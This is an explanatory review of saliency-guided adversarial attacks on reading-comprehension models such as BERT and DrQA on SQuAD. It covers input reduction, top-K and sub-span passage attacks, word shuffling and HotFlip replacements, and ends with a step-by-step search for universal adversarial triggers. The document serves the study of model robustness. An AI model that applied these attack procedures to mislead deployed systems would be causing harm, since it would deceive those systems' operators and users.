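# Saliency-guided adversarial attacks on reading-comprehension models and what they show about spurious correlations

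## Readers, saliency scores and shortcuts

A saliency method gives each word of an input a score that estimates how much the word contributed to a model's prediction. Researchers devised these methods to explain models, but the scores can also guide an adversarial attack, a deliberate edit to the input that exposes a fault in the model. The attacker may delete words with low scores, keep only words with high scores, replace important words, or write a distracting sentence around them. Models that answer questions about a passage often fail under such edits, and there are three competing accounts of why. The first is that the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that scores well on a benchmark without the comprehension the benchmark was meant to measure. The second is that the edited text is so unlike the training data that the model's behaviour on it is undefined. The third, more favourable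 to the model, is that the few words that suffice for the answer are a sound and compact explanation of it.

### How a reader picks an answer

In extractive question answering, a model called a reader answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. The best-known benchmark for the task is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the text, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs from 536 articles. One sample passage describes precipitation as a product of condensing water vapour "that falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

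Many readers find the span by scoring its two ends separately. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the version that *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (2019) treats as the standard design. The question and the passage enter the network as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token i the network computes a vector Tᵢ that depends on all the other tokens, those of the question included. Two further vectors, S for "start" and E for "end", then turn these into probabilities:

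P(start = i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S · Tₖ)

P(end = j) = exp(E · Tⱼ) / Σₖ exp(E · Tₖ)

The reader returns the span from i to j (j ≥ i) with the highest S · Tᵢ + E · Tⱼ. Multiplying the start and end probabilities ranks the spans in the same order, because the denominators are the same for every span. As an invented example, suppose "gravity" has a start probability of 0.80 and an end probability of 0.95, and "under" has a start probability of 0.15. The span "gravity" scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 and "under gravity" scores about 0.14, so the reader returns "gravity" with a confidence of 0.76. Training raises the log-probability of the correct start and end positions, regardless of how the network computes them.

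Two metrics grade the result, and both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlap. It treats prediction and reference as bags of tokens and combines precision (the share of predicted tokens that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of reference tokens that occur in the prediction):

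F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reader that returned "under gravity" would get an exact match of 0, a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3. If a question has several reference answers, the evaluation takes the highest F1 among them, then averages over questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, and attributed most of the mismatch to differences in where people started or ended the span, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

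In SQuAD 1.1, the version behind many of the early attacks, every question has an answer in its passage. A reader built for this version assigns probabilities that sum to one over the available positions, so it returns a span whatever text it receives. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) identified this guarantee of an answer as one cause of the problems with SQuAD readers, because a model only needs to select the span that seems most related to the question and never has to check that the text supports it. Their remedy, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them to look like the answerable ones and made sure that each passage contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty that the passage mentions but does not name, and the plausible wrong answer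 is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which the passage also mentions.

On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. BERT abstains by selecting a special token at the front of the input as its answer span. It gives a real answer only if its best real span outscores this null span by a margin that the developers tune on held-out data.

Scores fell sharply after the change. The strongest reader that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had an F1 of 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1, but 66.3% when trained and tested on 2.0, where a system that always abstains gets 48.9%. BERT narrowed the gap the same year. Devlin and colleagues reported 93.2% on 1.1 for their best combination of models, above the human figure of 91.2%, and 83.1% on 2.0 for a single model, still below the human 89.5%. The version matters in a more basic way for the attacks, because a 1.1 reader cannot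 abstain. If an attacker cuts a passage down to a handful of words and the reader still returns the old answer, it had to choose its answer from those words anyway.

### Scoring the words

The most direct saliency score comes from taking a word out and running the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased a word. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a simpler form, leave-one-out:

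g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here x is the input, y is the model's original prediction and f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. The score is positive when removing the word lowers that probability. The prediction need not be correct, so the score describes the model's behaviour and requires no answer key.

In the precipitation question again, the reader's confidence in "gravity" is 0.76 when the passage is intact. All the numbers in this table are invented.

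| Word removed from the question | Confidence in "gravity" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| causes | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| precipitation | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| to | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| fall | 0.52 | 0.24 |

"Causes" and "fall" matter most to this imaginary reader. "Precipitation" matters little, perhaps because the whole passage is about precipitation, so the word does not help narrow the search. The score for "to" is negative, so the reader was slightly more confident without it. Negative scores can be informative. For example, Li and colleagues found that a film-review sentiment model did better on "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" after they erased "skip". An attacker would start with "to" if they wanted to delete words without disturbing the answer, and target "causes" if they wanted to change it.

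Leave-one-out tests each word while all the others stay in place. If two words carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, and both get low scores although the model needs one of them. It is also slow, since a text of n words takes n extra runs of the model. Gradients are cheaper. A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers eᵢ, and calculus gives the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change. The gradient-times-embedding score is the dot product of the two:

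g(xᵢ) ≈ eᵢ · ∂f(y | x) / ∂eᵢ

To a first approximation, this score is how much the model's confidence would drop if the word's embedding were shrunk to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the words at once. Feng and colleagues reported that in their experiments this computational shortcut picked the same words for removal as the exhaustive search.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so it can miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrated this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the output. A reader that already assigns its answer a probability close to 1 may be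 in a similarly flat region.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with an uninformative baseline x′ and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying its average, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives x a score of 1, which equals the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), which the paper calls completeness. For text, the baseline can be a zero embedding, and adding up the scores for each dimension of a word's embedding gives one score for the word.

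The choice of baseline determines what the scores explain. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used a baseline that left the passage, image or table unchanged and emptied only the question, so their scores divide the question's effect on the model's output among its words.

Three other methods appear often in this literature. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the saliency maps of several noisy copies of the input, which reduces the noise in single gradients. LIME deletes many random subsets of the words, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's weights as scores. Attention-based methods take their scores from the weights a network uses to mix information between tokens. *UKP-SQUARE v2* (Sachdeva, Puerto and colleagues, 2022), which describes an online platform for comparing question-answering models, averages the weights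 from the first token to each of the others. These methods can rank the same words differently, and researchers disagree about whether any of them finds the cues that a model really uses.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Suppose a passage says, "The mayor opened the bridge in 1932, and crowds walked across it all night," and the question is "In what year did the mayor open the bridge?" A careful person finds where the passage mentions the opening and reads off its date. A much simpler rule also gives the correct answer by finding the words that the passage shares with the question and returning the only date nearby.

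If the question becomes "In what year did the mayor close the bridge?", the lazy rule still gives 1932, even though the passage doesn't answer the new question.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a reason for the answer. Here, a date near words that the passage shares with the question tends to be the answer. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from such a correlation, and it works on the benchmark but fails when the correlation no longer holds. Finding a spurious correlation in the data does not show that the model learned a shortcut, because the model might still have learned a rule based on the real reason for the answer. The ordinary test score can't show which rule the model learned either, because both rules do well on test questions from the same source as the training questions.

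SQuAD 1.1 probably offered correlations of this kind. To limit word overlap, Rajpurkar and colleagues disabled copy and paste on the paragraph and reminded the workers to use their own words. Even so, their simple logistic regression model reached 72.1% F1 on questions whose answer was a date, against 46.5% on those whose answer was a common noun phrase. They noted that for dates and numbers a passage usually has only a few plausible candidates. The questions in SQuAD 2.0 were designed to be hard to handle with the lazy rule. Its makers inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 20% were unanswerable because of an antonym, like "open" and "close" above, and 21% because of a swapped name, number or date.

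"Spurious" is a slightly harsh word for shared vocabulary, though. A sentence that shares words with the question is more likely to contain the answer, and people skim for such words too. The mistake is to choose an answer from the shared words alone.

### Two ways for an attack to succeed

Some attacks try to change the reader's answer without changing which answer is correct. The attacker adds a distractor (text that resembles an answer to the question but leaves the right answer as it was) or replaces a word with a near-synonym, and the attack succeeds if the reader switches to a wrong span. Other attacks remove information the reader should need, by deleting most of the question or reducing the passage to its highest-scoring words, and succeed if the reader still returns the same span. Researchers need evidence that the original answer is still correct in the first case, and that the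 remaining text no longer supports it in the second. The second is harder to show if the remaining text still contains the answer.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. Feng and colleagues counted an answer as unchanged only if the reader returned exactly the same span. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the distractor attack on SQuAD and reported average F1, which gives some credit for a partly correct span.

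A model may also be oversensitive or overstable. An oversensitive model changes its answer after an edit that leaves the right answer unchanged. The classic example is an image classifier that changes its label when someone adds noise too faint for a person to see. Overstability means that a model fails to react to a difference in meaning that should matter. Jia and Liang gave the example of two sentences, one in which Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and another in which Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. An overstable model treats the two as interchangeable.

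Whether a reader's answer changes does not determine whether the failure is oversensitivity or overstability. In the distractor attack, the right answer stays the same but the reader's answer changes, which fits the literal definition of oversensitivity. Yet Jia and Liang attributed the failure to overstability, because the reader could not distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

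A single apparent weakness can make a model insensitive to some edits and oversensitive to others. Mudrakarta and colleagues studied a network that answers questions about images and found that its highest saliency scores often fell on generic question words such as "what" and "how", while informative nouns often scored close to zero. When they replaced the subject of a question with an unrelated noun such as "copyrights", 75.6% of the answers that had been correct stayed the same. When they instead put an empty phrase such as "in not many words" before the question, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19%, with a question counted as wrong if any of three such phrases made the network answer it incorrectly. Three comparable phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me", reduced accuracy only to 46.9%. This comparison supports their diagnosis that the network relies too much on a few generic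 words, which the drop to 19% alone could not have done.

An unchanged answer is no easier to interpret. When a model keeps its answer after all but the top-scoring words of the passage are removed, Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. But the model might also keep its answer because it cannot abstain, or because the remaining words are enough to justify it.

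## Removing, keeping and reordering words by saliency

An attack can delete words from the question or the passage, and the choice affects how to interpret an unchanged answer. If the attack deletes only question words, the model can still return any span of the passage, so its original answer must still score higher than every other span. Deleting passage words also removes some of those competing spans. Shuffling the passage changes only the word order, which helps separate the effect of missing words from the effect of broken grammar.

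### Deleting question words one at a time

Input reduction, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2018, shortens a question for as long as the reader's answer stays the same. They ran it on SQuAD questions with DrQA, a reader from before BERT that passes the words of the passage through a recurrent network. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the reader on the full question and passage, and record the span it returns.
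2. Score every word still in the question, using the gradient-times-embedding score.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the reader on the shorter question.
4. If the reader returns exactly the same span, go back to step 2. If it returns a different span, restore the last word and stop.

The passage stays intact. Because the model must still return its original span, right or wrong, its accuracy on the shortened questions equals its accuracy on the originals by construction. The experiment measures how short the questions get and whether people can still answer them.

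Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can end the search too early. Deleting that word might change the answer when deleting the next-lowest would not. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which tries several of the lowest-scoring words at each step and carries more than one shortened question forward. For a question that currently has L words, the number of candidates is

max(1, min(k, L − 3))

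with k set to 5. A question of eight or more words gets five candidates, a six-word question gets three, and a question of four words or fewer gets one. Larger beams gave comparable results. The search can produce several different leftovers of the same minimum length.

One of their examples uses a passage about two American football teams preparing for the Super Bowl. The Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The reader correctly returns "Stanford University" at every step below. The two probabilities are for the start and end of the span, and the last column gives their product.

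| Question at this step | Word deleted next | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
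| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | (end) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first deletion already damages the question, because it removes "Broncos", the only word that tells the two teams apart. That word has the lowest score in the full question, and the model becomes no less confident without it. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the model was not trained to lower its confidence when a question stops making sense. The question's wording may also contribute. "Where did ... practice" is closer in form to "practiced at Stanford University" than to a sentence about using a practice facility, so the model may not have needed the team's name to choose between them. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would test this directly. If the model still returned Stanford, the answer would be wrong and would show that the model was not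 using the team's name.

The last deletion, which removes "Where", cuts the product from 0.84 to 0.20, but it stands because the stopping rule depends only on which span has the highest score. An attacker who also required a confidence of at least 0.5 would have stopped one step earlier, at "Where did practice Super?", which is a poor question but still shows that the answer should be a place.

Such a sharp fall was unusual. Across SQuAD, confidence was only slightly lower on reduced questions than on the originals, and the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. In one case, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". The model returned "Colorado Springs experiments" both times, with a confidence of 0.78 for the full question and 0.91 for the single word. Feng and colleagues found similarly short reduced inputs on two other tasks, averaging 1.50 words for judging whether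 one sentence follows from another and 2.30 for questions about images.

The procedure rescores the question after every deletion, which matters because one deletion can rearrange all the other scores. Another example from Feng and colleagues begins with "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" has the highest score of the remaining words. After one more deletion it has the lowest, so the procedure removes it next. They call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that deleting a word hardly changes the model's output but greatly changes the importance of the other words. As a result, the words that survive input reduction are often not the ones that a saliency map of the full question would highlight.

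### Can people answer what is left?

Feng and colleagues took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowdworkers and the reduced versions to another, both with the passage. Human F1 was 80.58 on the originals and 31.72 on the reduced questions, while the model's answers were the same for both. The crowdworkers could presumably still guess some answers from the passage and a word like "where".

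In a second test, workers saw the original question with two shortened versions of the same length, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random. They preferred the version from input reduction 53.70% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, so the words that input reduction kept looked almost random to people.

The questions left after input reduction are far from random to the model. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with pretrained models and also tested the models on randomly shortened questions. BERT had an F1 of 87.74 on 2,000 SQuAD questions. Its score was unchanged after input reduction, as the procedure guarantees, but fell to 26.42 after random deletion to the same lengths. People given 100 examples of each kind had an F1 of 91.2 on the original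 questions, 41.6 on BERT's reduced questions and 26.5 on the randomly shortened ones. People and BERT therefore did about equally badly on the randomly shortened questions, and BERT did much better than people only on the questions reduced for BERT.

Given this comparison, the short lengths show only that a search querying BERT at every step can usually find about two words in each question that preserve BERT's answer. Two words of a question are not generally enough for BERT to give the same answer.

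Pretraining did not make the reduced questions much longer. SQuAD questions in this experiment averaged 11.54 tokens before reduction, 2.32 after reduction with BERT, and 2.65 after reduction with XLNet, a larger pretrained model. BERT's confidence was higher on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that people find the pretrained models' leftover words no easier to interpret than DrQA's, but their comparison seems to mix two metrics. They list Feng and colleagues' human score of 31.7 for DrQA as exact match, next to 32.0 for BERT, but Feng and colleagues report it as F1, and the F1 for BERT is 41.6. If Feng and colleagues' label is right, people did somewhat better on BERT's leftover words than on DrQA's, although the two studies used different questions and different people.

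They also report that the most common reduced question on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%, but this figure is too uncertain to support much of an argument. If BERT kept its answer on 40% of examples after the whole question was removed, empty questions alone should yield an F1 of roughly 35. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, measured this directly with a larger BERT and got 12.0. The 40% also fits badly with the random baseline in the paper that reports it. Random fragments of the same lengths matched the reduced questions exactly only 1% to 2% of the time, even though two empty questions always match. The empty cases may have been left out of that comparison.

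### Training the reader to be unsure

If the fault is misplaced confidence, it should be possible to train some of it away. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the whole training set and collected the leftovers. They then fine-tuned the reader to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum runs over the ordinary training examples x and rewards the correct answer y. The second runs over the reduced examples x̃ and rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.001 for SQuAD.

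| DrQA on SQuAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Mean length of reduced questions | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| Human F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| Workers preferring them to random deletions | 53.70% | 62.75% |

The Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52, and most people could answer that from the passage. As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on questions shortened at random to the same lengths, which improved neither the accuracy nor the leftovers. The benefit therefore depended on training against the particular fragments that fooled the model, rather than on broken questions in general. The repair was partial, since human F1 on the new leftovers was still about 29 points below the 80.58 for full questions.

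Longpre and colleagues applied a similar penalty to BERT from the start of fine-tuning, and human F1 on the shortened questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7. For a reader trained on SQuAD, the penalty lowered F1 by 0.8 points on SQuAD and raised it by 3.1 on Jia and Liang's distractor attack. Averaged over six training sets, however, it lowered F1 by 0.6 points on the distractor attack and by 2.7 points on datasets from other sources. A reader can therefore need more intelligible questions to keep its answer and still be no more reliable on new data.

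### Keeping only the salient part of the passage

The sub-span and top-K attacks change the passage but not the question. Sachdeva and colleagues built both into UKP-SQuARE v2. They took the two selection rules from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020), which used them to extract explanations. Both attacks first run the model on the full passage and score each passage word by its contribution to the answer.

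The sub-span attack keeps one contiguous stretch of k words. For a window that starts at word s, the total score is

W(s) = g(xₛ) + g(xₛ₊₁) + … + g(xₛ₊ₖ₋₁)

and the attacker looks for the s that makes W(s) largest. There is no need to add up each window from scratch. Moving the window one word to the right adds one score and drops another:

W(s + 1) = W(s) + g(xₛ₊ₖ) − g(xₛ)

The attacker then replaces the passage with the best window, runs the reader on the same question and checks whether the answer stays the same. If none of the scores is negative, no window can score higher than the whole passage, so the attacker has to fix the length k in advance.

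The top-K attack keeps the K words with the highest scores, whether or not they are adjacent, and puts them in their original order to form the new passage.

Take the invented question "Who took the cup at the 1950 regatta?" and this passage, with an invented score after each word:

At (0.01) the (0.01) 1950 (0.20) regatta (0.12), held (0.02) in (0.01) June (0.03), Ortiz (0.40) beat (0.08) Novak (0.15) and (0.02) took (0.25) the (0.03) cup (0.22).

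In this example, both attacks keep five words. The window from "June" to "and" totals 0.68. Moving it one word to the right drops "June" and adds "took", which raises the total to 0.68 − 0.03 + 0.25 = 0.90. Moving it again drops "Ortiz" and lowers the total to 0.53, and no other window reaches 0.90. The five words with the highest individual scores are "Ortiz", "took", "cup", "1950" and "Novak".

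| Attack | New passage | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-span, k = 5 | Ortiz beat Novak and took | 0.90 |
| Top-K, K = 5 | 1950 Ortiz Novak took cup | 1.22 |

Suppose the reader returns "Ortiz" for both, so both attacks succeed. In the sub-span text, Ortiz still took something, but the cup, the year and the regatta are gone. A strict reader should abstain, but most people would probably still answer "Ortiz" because they would assume that whoever asked the question had supplied a relevant text.

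The top-K text keeps the year and the cup but loses "beat" and "and", so "Novak" now stands directly before "took cup". A person reading this literally might well answer "Novak". If the model did the same, the attack would count as a failure, even though the model had made a sensible guess from the words available. A failed top-K attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Both attacks also make the old answer easier to keep. The full passage has 14 words and 105 possible spans, while a five-word passage has 15 spans. Only two people's names remain in either string, so a reader that only looked for a name to match "who" would have an even chance of keeping its answer. Longpre and colleagues gave this as their reason for reducing only questions. If the attacker may delete anything except the predicted answer, the trivial solution is to delete everything else. With K = 1 the new passage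 here would be "Ortiz", and a reader that cannot abstain must return it with a confidence of 1.

Longer answers create the opposite problem. If the answer is "Colorado Springs experiments" and "Springs" is not among the top K words, the model cannot return the original span, so the attack fails for a reason unrelated to comprehension.

Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the attacks with a question that depends on Super Bowl 50. After the sub-span attack, the remaining text has no information about Super Bowl 50, yet the model still gives the correct answer. They think a robust system would have returned "not enough information", and suggest that this model was matching words between the question and passage without accounting for the finer points of the question. In their top-K example, the attack leaves an ungrammatical string that also lacks "Super Bowl 50", and the model's answer does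 not change.

Word matching is a reasonable guess, but this case cannot confirm it. The model may have had no way to abstain, and a model that treats the text as relevant to the question, as a person might, would behave the same way. Sachdeva and colleagues published the platform in 2022 as a system demonstration, with single examples but no success rates or control condition. A useful control would keep the answer together with four randomly chosen words from the same passage. If the model still gave the same answer nearly as often, the saliency scores would be contributing little, and most of the effect would come from having so few spans to choose from.

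### Broken grammar and shuffled words

Top-K keeps the remaining words in their original order but can still break the syntax. It tends to remove articles, prepositions and conjunctions first if their scores are low, and this removes cues to who did what to whom. Words that were far apart end up next to each other, as "Novak" and "took" did. Removing "not" can reverse a claim. Knowing how much readers depend on grammar and word order in general helps in judging whether a reader that keeps its answer after these changes was ever using grammar.

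Sugawara and colleagues tested whether questions in ten reading-comprehension datasets require particular skills. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the normal training data, then altered the test passages to remove the information that a given skill would need. If the model still answers a question correctly, the question can be solved without that skill. If it fails, a different model might still solve the question without that skill. The test is therefore better evidence about the questions than about how the model normally answers them.

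Four of their alterations affect grammar and order. One replaced function words such as "the", "of" and "who" with placeholders. The other three shuffled whole sentences, the words within each sentence, or the words across the entire passage. To keep the correct answer intact, they cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments. If the answer has three words, other three-word phrases also stay intact, so the text is less scrambled than if each word were shuffled separately. They averaged the results for each kind of shuffling over five runs.

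| Change to the passage | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 81.9 | 63.6 | 68.8 |
| Function words removed | 80.7 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Sentences shuffled | 90.3 | 80.7 | 53.7 | 66.8 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 62.1 | 64.4 | 43.1 | 59.7 |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 35.9 | 52.4 | 23.6 | 51.7 |

The figures are F1 scores, except on RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, where they are accuracy. Sentence order hardly matters on SQuAD, where questions rarely need more than one sentence to answer, but it matters more on HotpotQA, where answering often requires combining facts from several places. Across all ten datasets, the model kept on average 95.4% of its original score with the sentences reordered, 89.2% with function words removed and 78.5% with the words within each sentence shuffled.

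Removing the function words is the closest of these to top-K. On SQuAD 1.1 it took out roughly a third of each passage but lowered the model's score by only about 11 points, so the model can evidently find the right span without much of the grammar. This makes a successful top-K attack weaker evidence of a spurious correlation, because the content words of a passage often do identify the answer. Sugawara and colleagues inspected 20 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly on the intact text and judged that a person could solve all 20 without the function words, while the model solved 86.7%.

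Shuffling all the words in a passage cut F1 on SQuAD 1.1 by more than half, so the model was not treating the text as an unordered bag of words. For the same 20 questions, the annotators judged 40% solvable after this shuffle, and the model solved 53.3%. When words were shuffled only within sentences, the figures were 70% for the annotators and 70.5% for the model. These differences are small for a sample of this size, and they give little sign that the model was using cues on SQuAD that people could not. The gap was much wider on RACE, where shuffling the whole passage left 30% solvable for people and 75% for the model. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that the RACE answer options contain clues to the correct answer.

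On SQuAD 2.0, where a model can abstain, shuffling the words across the passage lowered F1 on the answerable questions from 82.6 to 9.1 and raised it on the unanswerable ones from 79.9 to 95.5. The overall F1 of 52.4 combines these two results and is little better than the 50.1 a model would get by always abstaining, so the model evidently abstained on most questions. The answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 come from SQuAD 1.1, where the same kind of model kept an F1 of 35.9 on shuffled passages. Much of the apparent insensitivity to word order on SQuAD 1.1 may therefore come from forcing the model to answer.

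Some of the loss came from unfamiliarity with shuffled text. When Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT on shuffled passages as well as testing it on them, F1 on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 35.9 to 68.0 for the whole-passage shuffle and from 62.1 to 82.4 for the shuffle within sentences. The words therefore hold enough information to answer most SQuAD questions even with little of their order, and a model trained on normal text does not use all of that information. On SQuAD 2.0 the same training brought the whole-passage score back to 80.6, but that score is harder to trust because F1 on the unanswerable questions reached 97.1, compared with 79.9 for intact text. The shuffling procedure may have left a clue about which questions to decline, since an unanswerable question has no correct answer to set the length of the segments.

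Classifiers appear less sensitive to word order than reading-comprehension models. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in the inputs to BERT models trained on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or whether two sentences agree. On many tasks, 75% to 90% of correct predictions stayed the same. They trace this to superficial cues, such as the sentiment of single keywords or the similarity of words in the two sentences. One adjective is often enough to determine a sentiment label, but a reading-comprehension model has to pick one span out of a whole passage, so the GLUE figures may not apply to question answering.

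Training can make models more sensitive to word order. Pham and colleagues found that training models to capture word order improved performance on most GLUE tasks and on SQuAD 2.0. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) trained models to label permuted text as invalid and reported a significant increase in sensitivity to word order on tasks including question answering. Like the entropy penalty, this method trains models to reject damaged text.

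All of these shuffles move words at random, without using saliency scores. They measure the average effect of disorder on readers, which may be a poor guide to the worst case. Random deletion of question words, for example, left BERT with an F1 of 26.42, while guided deletion to the same length changed none of its answers. A guided shuffle might search for the most garbled ordering of a passage that still preserves the answer, or move only the words with the highest saliency scores. A brief search found no published test of guided shuffling on extractive readers.

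## Replacing words and adding sentences

Other attacks replace words or add a sentence but leave the passage's evidence in place. They expose a mistake only if the correct answer stays the same after the edit, and some researchers have checked this much more carefully than others.

### Estimating the effect of a replacement

An attacker can use saliency scores to find which word matters, but not to choose its replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a passage of 120, there are 3.6 million possible single-word replacements, far too many to run the model on each. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effect of every replacement from one gradient.

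Let J be the model's loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The attacker wants to raise J. Suppose position i holds the word a, with embedding e(a), and the attacker considers replacing it with b. The swap moves the input by e(b) − e(a) at that position and changes nothing else. For a small move, the change in a function is roughly the move times the gradient, so

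ΔJ ≈ [e(b) − e(a)] · ∂J/∂eᵢ

As with gradient-based saliency, one forward and one backward pass cover every position, and each candidate then costs only a dot product.

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the gradient at the word "opened" is (2, −1) and the embedding of "opened" is (0.2, 0.6). The attacker has two candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Move from "opened" | Estimated change in loss |
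|---|---|---|---|
| launched | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 |
| unveiled | (0.1, 0.9) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5 |

"Launched" should hurt the model and "unveiled" should help it, so the attacker tries "launched".

If the replacement is a zero vector instead of a real word, the formula's estimate becomes −e(a) · ∂J/∂eᵢ, which is the gradient-times-embedding saliency score divided by the model's confidence. Scoring a word for removal is therefore a special case of scoring a replacement.

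The estimate is reliable only for small moves, and the distance from one word to another may not be small. When making several changes in a row, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each one and use beam search. With a beam of width b and at most r changes, this takes about b × r forward and backward passes. An exact search would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

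HotFlip tests its attack mainly on a news classifier that reads text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. With beam search, the attack made the classifier wrong with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the articles, far more than an attack that tried random letters. The attack succeeded against 98.16% of articles before retraining, 95.63% after the classifier had trained on randomly altered text, and 69.32% after it had trained on HotFlip's own examples. The edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

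Whole words are harder to replace, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace common function words. Under these rules, they found successful examples with one or two changes for only 41 reviews, or 2% of those their sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. Since so few replacements kept the meaning and fooled this classifier, a high success rate for a word-replacement attack is a reason to check how strictly the attacker preserved meaning. HotFlip does not depend on the task, and UKP-SQuARE v2 also offers it for question answering.

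### One phrase for many passages

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to search for a single phrase that works on almost any passage. They chose a wrong answer in advance and looked for the surrounding words t that make the reader return it:

minimise over t: the average of L(target answer | question, t + passage)

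L is the reader's loss for the target answer, summed over the start and end positions of the span. The average runs over many questions of one type, such as those that begin with "why". The search has four steps:

1. Put the target answer inside the phrase and fill the other positions with "the".
2. Add the phrase to the front of a batch of passages and compute the gradient of the loss at each filler position, averaged over the batch.
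3. For each position, find the vocabulary words e′ that minimise (e′ − e) · (average gradient), where e is the current word's embedding.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest actual loss on the batch, and repeat from step 2.

The rule in step 3 is HotFlip's with the sign reversed, because this attacker wants to lower the loss on a chosen wrong answer. Averaging the gradient favours words that shift the model's prediction in the same direction whatever the passage is about.

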